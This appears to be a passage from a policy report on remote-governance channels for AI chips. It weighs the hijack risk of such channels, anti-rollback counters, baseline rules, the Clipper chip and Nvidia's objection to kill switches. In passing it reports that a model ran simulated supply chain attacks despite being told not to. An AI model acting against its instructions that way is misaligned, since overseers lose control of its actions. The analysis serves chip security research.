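After a malicious update, the vendor normally releases a clean version and tells everyone to install it. cPGuard's maker needed two releases, one to remove a hidden way back into customers' servers and another to remove a scheduled task. AOMEI repaired its servers, but The Hacker News points out that this left the backdoor on machines that already had it.

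An anti-rollback counter can make recovery harder. For example, a malicious version 8 could raise a chip's counter from 7 to 1,000. The chip would then reject the genuine version 9, and it could not lower the counter because the hardware only counts up. The Update Framework's root keyholders can undo a similar attack by replacing keys, but a hardware counter has no such reset.

The signers could number the repaired version 1,000. But if the malicious update had raised the counter to its highest possible value, every later release would have to carry that same number, and the counter could never again exclude an old release. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in its eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn once to store a number permanently. If each increase in the counter burned one fuse, a malicious update could use them all.

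Ordinary firmware should therefore be unable to change the counter. Startup code that no update can change could raise it one step at a time, and only on a separately signed instruction. The signers could withhold that instruction until the staged release had finished, so that owners could return to the previous version if the new one failed, although an attacker could also return to the previous version during that period.

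A chip whose update code no longer works cannot install a repair. eScan's malware blocked further updates on ordinary computers, but their owners could still apply a fix by hand. Repairing the chips might require technicians to connect equipment to each one. At half an hour per chip, 100,000 chips would take 50,000 hours, or about two months for 100 technicians working eight hours a day. A flexHEG enclosure could make this repair impossible, since it erases the device's keys or destroys the chip when someone opens it. The owner might then have to replace the whole device, as many Viasat customers replaced their modems.

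A protected second copy of the update code would avoid most of these visits. The chip could start from this copy, check the signatures on a repaired version and install it. An attacker could not damage a copy that no update can overwrite, but the manufacturer could not correct a mistake in it either.

### Baseline rules that nobody can revoke

The flexHEG papers propose something similar for the rules themselves. A chip whose licence or policy update had expired would fall back to permanent baseline rules instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a "bill of rights" that guarantees some computing whatever the authorities decide. A hijacker who withheld licences, or signers who could not agree on an update, could then restrict the chips but not shut them down.

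The baseline might permit any work on a small cluster if the chips could verify that the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to be part of a larger cluster. It might also permit specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as answering users' questions with a particular model. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips used for running finished models could then operate without a licence, so hijacking the licence servers would not affect them. But the approvals would be permanent, and people may discover that a model is dangerous long after its release.

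The baseline would protect owners against a false rule only if policy updates could not change it. Petrie and Aarne say that this requires a part of the chip's logic that nobody can modify. They also say that the right level is hard to choose, because a generous baseline would leave the authorities little control and a very strict one would be almost the same as having no baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of flexHEG to lack baseline rules because the rules would be so difficult to build.

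The main drawback is that the authorities could not fix a flaw in the baseline without the owners' cooperation. Suppose the test for a small cluster contained an error that let 10,000 chips pass as 100. An owner who discovered it could let the licences expire, fall back to the baseline and train a large model under rules meant for small experiments. The authorities could publish a correction but could not force the chips to accept it, and the owner exploiting the error would have the least reason to install it.

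## How far the precedents carry over to AI chips

Defences and repair plans matter only if somebody is likely to attack a chip policy channel. The case for expecting an attack rests mostly on what has happened to other software, and it has four premises:

1. Capable attackers have repeatedly hijacked trusted update channels.
2. A chip policy channel would share the features that made this possible.
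3. Its value would draw attackers of the same kind.
4. Its defences would not reliably stop them.

If all four hold, governments should expect somebody to hijack such a channel while it is in use. Whether to build one would still depend on how much harm the hijack could do and how much good the rules would do before then.

### Counting the hijacks

Capable attackers have hijacked update channels in many cases besides those described so far. *Breaking trust*, a 2020 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, covers 115 software supply chain incidents over ten years and links 27 attacks to states. States hijacked updates more often than other attackers, and eight of the eleven attacks linked to China used this method. In 2013, attackers who probably worked for North Korea hijacked the automatic updates of two file-sharing services and used the machines of the services' customers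 to flood South Korean government websites with traffic.

*Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the Atlantic Council's data, reports that 25% of the 117 attacks recorded by then, or about 29, hit software updates. The dataset, *Software Supply Chain Security* (2023), has since grown to 250 entries, consisting of 168 attacks and 82 disclosures of weaknesses attackers could have used.

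Some of these would not count as hijacks in this report. The study opens with a fake Flash Player update, which imitated a vendor's update but did not come through the vendor's channel. Individual entries also need checking, since the study dates the discovery of the CCleaner attack to 2018 instead of 2017.

The collections miss other cases altogether. The Atlantic Council calls its figures a lower bound because it could include only publicly known incidents. CNCF's *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises* collects examples of different kinds of attack and does not aim to be complete. It omits Flame, and its newest entries date from 2024. Besides NotPetya, it includes another destructive attack, from 2022, that delivered data-wiping malware through a legitimate update mechanism.

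Totals also vary with the definition. Malik (2026), in *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, counts more than 400 incidents in under seven months, compared with the Atlantic Council's 250 in over a decade. Attacks may have become more common, but Malik works for Rubrik, a security company that sells protection against them and also drew on data from its own customers.

None of these sources can show how likely a hijack is, because nobody counts the channels that attackers never hijacked. The calculation would be

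yearly chance of a hijack = hijacks / (number of channels × years).

If the 29 attacks fell on 10,000 channels over ten years, the yearly chance for each channel was about 0.03%, or 0.3% over a decade. If only 200 channels were valuable enough to interest a capable attacker, the yearly chance was about 1.5%, or 14% over a decade. Both channel counts are invented, and the resulting estimates differ almost fiftyfold. A chip policy channel would be among the valuable ones, but it would also be better defended than most of them.

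### What a chip channel would share with the hijacked ones

The Atlantic Council found that hijackers usually compromised build servers and distribution tools, and rarely attacked the cryptography. A chip policy channel would also have build servers and distribution tools, but it would differ from the hijacked channels in other ways, some of which favour the defenders.

| Feature | Most hijacked channels | Proposed chip policy channel | Effect on the risk |
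|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an update | Large programs that change often | Possibly one number or a short rule | Lower, unless updates carry general firmware |
| Approval | One company | Several governments | Lower, if they check independently |
| Speed of release | Most customers within days or weeks | Staged, or within minutes in an emergency | Lower only for staged releases |
| Isolated sites | Some customers had them | Likely at sensitive data centres | Lower for theft, little change for sabotage |
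| Installation | Customers can delay or decline | Licences make it compulsory | Higher |
| Variety of machines | Mixed | Many identical chips | Higher |

The most important difference may be that installing AI chip policy updates would be compulsory. At least 45% of SolarWinds' Orion customers avoided the backdoor because they had not installed an affected version. If Orion had needed a licence that required the latest version, hardly any of them would have avoided it once their licences came up for renewal.

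AI chips are also unusually uniform. O'Gara and colleagues note that their supply depends on a few companies, with Nvidia dominant in design and Taiwan's TSMC in manufacturing. They consider this an advantage for governance, since rules could apply only to high-end data centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This concentration would also let a single hijack reach a large share of the world's capacity for advanced AI.

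Small updates are easier to review, but that advantage could disappear as the design grows. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, supports hardware-enabled verification and calls for secure updates to the guarantee processor's firmware, to fix security flaws and possibly change the rules. Firmware updates this broad are much harder to review than a change to a training limit.

Isolation gives only partial protection against a hijacked update. In 2014, staff at Japan's Monju reactor noticed suspicious activity on a control room computer after a hijacked update to GOM Player, a free video program. The attackers took more than 40,000 emails, according to the Atlantic Council, which thinks they probably had not meant to reach the reactor. A one-way inbound data link would have kept the emails inside but still let the malicious update in.

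### How much of the risk is new

Someone who hijacked the manufacturer's firmware channel could already disable chips or tamper with their computations, so adding a policy channel would create only part of the danger.

Let v be the yearly chance that somebody hijacks the manufacturer's firmware channel, s the share of chips that install the malicious version before anyone discovers it, and H the harm if every chip did. The expected harm today is v·s·H. A policy channel has its own yearly chance of a hijack, c, and its own harm, h. If its licences also force owners to install the manufacturer's firmware, the share of chips affected rises to s′. The added risk is then

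v·(s′ − s)·H + c·h.

Suppose, for example, that v = 1%, s = 30% and s′ = 90%, and that the policy channel carries only numbers within a fixed range, so that c = 0.5% and h is a fifth of H. Today's expected harm is 0.3% of H a year. Forcing owners to install firmware adds 0.6% of H, and the policy channel adds 0.1%. In this example, most of the added risk comes from owners no longer being able to decline firmware updates.

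The total could also fall. If several governments had to co-sign the manufacturer's firmware and this cut v from 1% to 0.2%, the expected harm would be 0.28% of H, slightly below today's. The figures are invented, but they show that part of the problem is the existing channel, where one company's signature is enough, and that a better design could fix this.

The policy channel would be valuable, so it would probably attract the same sort of attackers as the hijacked software update channels did. Google's threat researchers found that state spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted AI models and research in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, warns that states may try to hack such mechanisms.

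Chip owners trying to escape the rules would be a new kind of attacker, because today's firmware sets no limits on training for them to evade.

### Whether the defences would hold

None of the hijacked vendors required several parties to sign an update, and nobody has built a complete flexHEG device for attackers to test. IFP proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a mature prototype that industry would then develop further.

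Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around both the security features in AI chips and the devices attached to them until research makes substantial progress. This serious warning mostly concerns owners who try to evade the rules on chips they hold. Opening an enclosure to free one chip does not let someone send rules to all the others. The warning would also apply to hijacks if opening one chip revealed a secret shared by all of them, so each chip should have its own keys.

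The same paper describes ways to check compliance without changing what a chip does. Three of its six kinds of verification rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These could expose a forbidden training run but could not halt it, and how well they work depends on how many people know about the run and whether those people talk. Governments that could accept slower enforcement would have less need for a channel that can stop chips.

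### Whether AI makes hijacks cheaper

OPSShield attributed the speed of the cPGuard attack to AI tools and wrote, in a statement quoted by Zorz, that such attacks are "getting faster and cheaper to run". But a skilled person might have worked as fast without AI, and OPSShield, as the victim, has some reason to favour an explanation that makes its attacker sound formidable.

Controlled tests provide better evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately left a way in. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours instead of 42.6, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.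 In September, AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated software supply chain attacks more often than earlier models, though it may have recognised that it was in a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The December test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

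Criminals are already using AI to work faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's researchers described a group that used an AI chatbot to build a set of cooperating agents. After breaking into a company's cloud systems, the group planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

Lower costs matter most for attackers who previously could not afford an attack. A few hundred thousand dollars would hardly deter a state prepared to spend months inside SolarWinds, but it might deter a criminal group. Lower costs also let attackers try many times. If an attempt costs $168 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts cost $168,000 and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the defenders never notice, which is unrealistic for a closely watched channel.

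AI would help an attacker less with the slow, manual parts of a well-designed channel. Even if AI made it easier to break into an online server, that would not give an attacker a signing key kept in a safe, or change the hash that officials in another country computed on their own machine. Licence servers would be more exposed because they have to be online. Signers could also use AI tools to look for backdoors in firmware before approving it, but whether that would outweigh the attackers' gains is unknown.

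### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, published the best-known objection to controlling them remotely, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes it to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

Reber argues that a weakness is still a weakness even if a government wanted it there. A kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who gained control of it could use it. It would also deliberately create a single point of failure, which secure systems avoid by having several layers of protection. Nvidia's processors also run in medical scanners, air traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a failure could affect people who have nothing to do with AI development. Governments and companies worked together to remove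 Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that researchers discovered in ordinary processors. Reber considers a flaw built into hardware on purpose worse, because it would be permanent and the owner could not turn it off.

Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them using copies of the keys held in escrow by a third party. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and he argues that the mere existence of government access destroyed users' confidence.

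The details of the Clipper scheme strengthen the comparison in one respect, because the scheme used a form of multi-party control but had a flaw elsewhere that let users avoid government access. The government split each chip's key between two agencies, so neither could decrypt messages alone. Every message carried a field that let the government recover that message's key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then communicate without giving the government access. Requiring several governments' signatures on a policy update would be similarly useless if a chip had a second, weaker path to the same function.

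Blaze's method let users escape government access but did not let outsiders listen in, so it is a better precedent for owners evading chip rules than for criminals seizing control of the chips. The comparison is also weaker because escrow required a store of secret keys for every device, while a policy channel needs only signing keys. A thief who copied the escrow store could have read messages recorded years earlier. Stolen signing keys would be dangerous, but the remaining signers could replace them, and they would not by themselves reveal past work.

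### What advocates answer

Supporters of hardware controls also treat the Clipper chip as a warning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) contrasts it with a security module that helps deter theft by letting a device run only legitimate firmware and operating systems. CNAS recommends more research funding.

Several advocates reply that Reber's objection applies to secret controls. BusinessWorld defines a backdoor as a hidden way around a system's normal security checks, and a policy channel with a published design would not fit that definition. The Clipper chip's encryption algorithm was classified, while IFP wants hardware-enabled verification developed in the open so that independent researchers can look for vulnerabilities and backdoors. Requiring several parties to sign updates would also weaken the objection that the channel is a single point of failure. Nvidia's firmware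 channel is more open to that objection, since one company controls the signing.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a narrower reply about location checks. It says the software would be transparent, under the owner's control, and unable to slow or stop a chip, and would use secure channels that Nvidia already operates. This is convincing for software that only reports where a chip is, but it does not apply to flexHEG, whose guarantee processor can stop a chip against its owner's wishes.

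Even with open designs and shared signing, the owner would still lose control, which is Reber's complaint. He accepts optional software, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the user controls it, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Giving the remote control to five dealers and requiring three to agree makes abuse less likely, but the driver still cannot refuse. Advocates would say that rules on dangerous training runs have to bind people who would prefer to refuse. Better engineering cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about who should have authority over the chips.

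Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips with few conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the company had built its own location verification technology, and Nvidia later decided to require some foreign cloud companies to run monitoring software. Software that a supplier makes a condition of sale is less optional than Reber's argument suggests, though it still cannot switch a chip off.

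### China's questions about the H20

In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. CPO Magazine reports that the agency claimed to have information from unnamed American security experts that the chips could be tracked and disabled remotely. Nvidia denied having such controls.

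The dispute shows that suspicion of a remote switch can endanger sales even when nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Buyers of a governed chip would know that it had one. An open design would let them inspect the chip's rules, and a state that held one of the signing keys might be able to block rules aimed at it. But the state would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a second, hidden control. A state that doubted this could buy or build chips outside the scheme, and the policy channel would govern less of the world's computing power.

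### The case against an early rollout

The findings of Baker and colleagues, who include the computing-policy researcher Lennart Heim, are a reason not to rely on these mechanisms soon. The paper calls for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which friendly experts try to break a system, and notes that states might have to replace AI chips that prove insecure. A flaw found after millions of governed chips are in use would therefore cost far more than one found in a prototype.

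Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take years to displace older ones, so governments that waited for a crisis before starting could not use them to respond to it. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* calls for designs that could be in use within one to five years, preferably through firmware updates or additions to existing chips. It also favours local checks, which would reduce the need for outside servers. But a mechanism delivered through the manufacturer's firmware depends on that company's signing key, the arrangement that failed at SolarWinds and ASUS.

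Governments could reduce the danger by starting with chips that only report, and adding the ability to disable them only after outside experts had spent several years attacking the design. This is close to what the draft Chip Security Act would allow, since it prohibits features that disable chips without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The precaution would work only if an ordinary update could not turn reporting firmware into enforcement firmware. Otherwise a hijacker could gain the ability to disable chips before governments had decided to use it.
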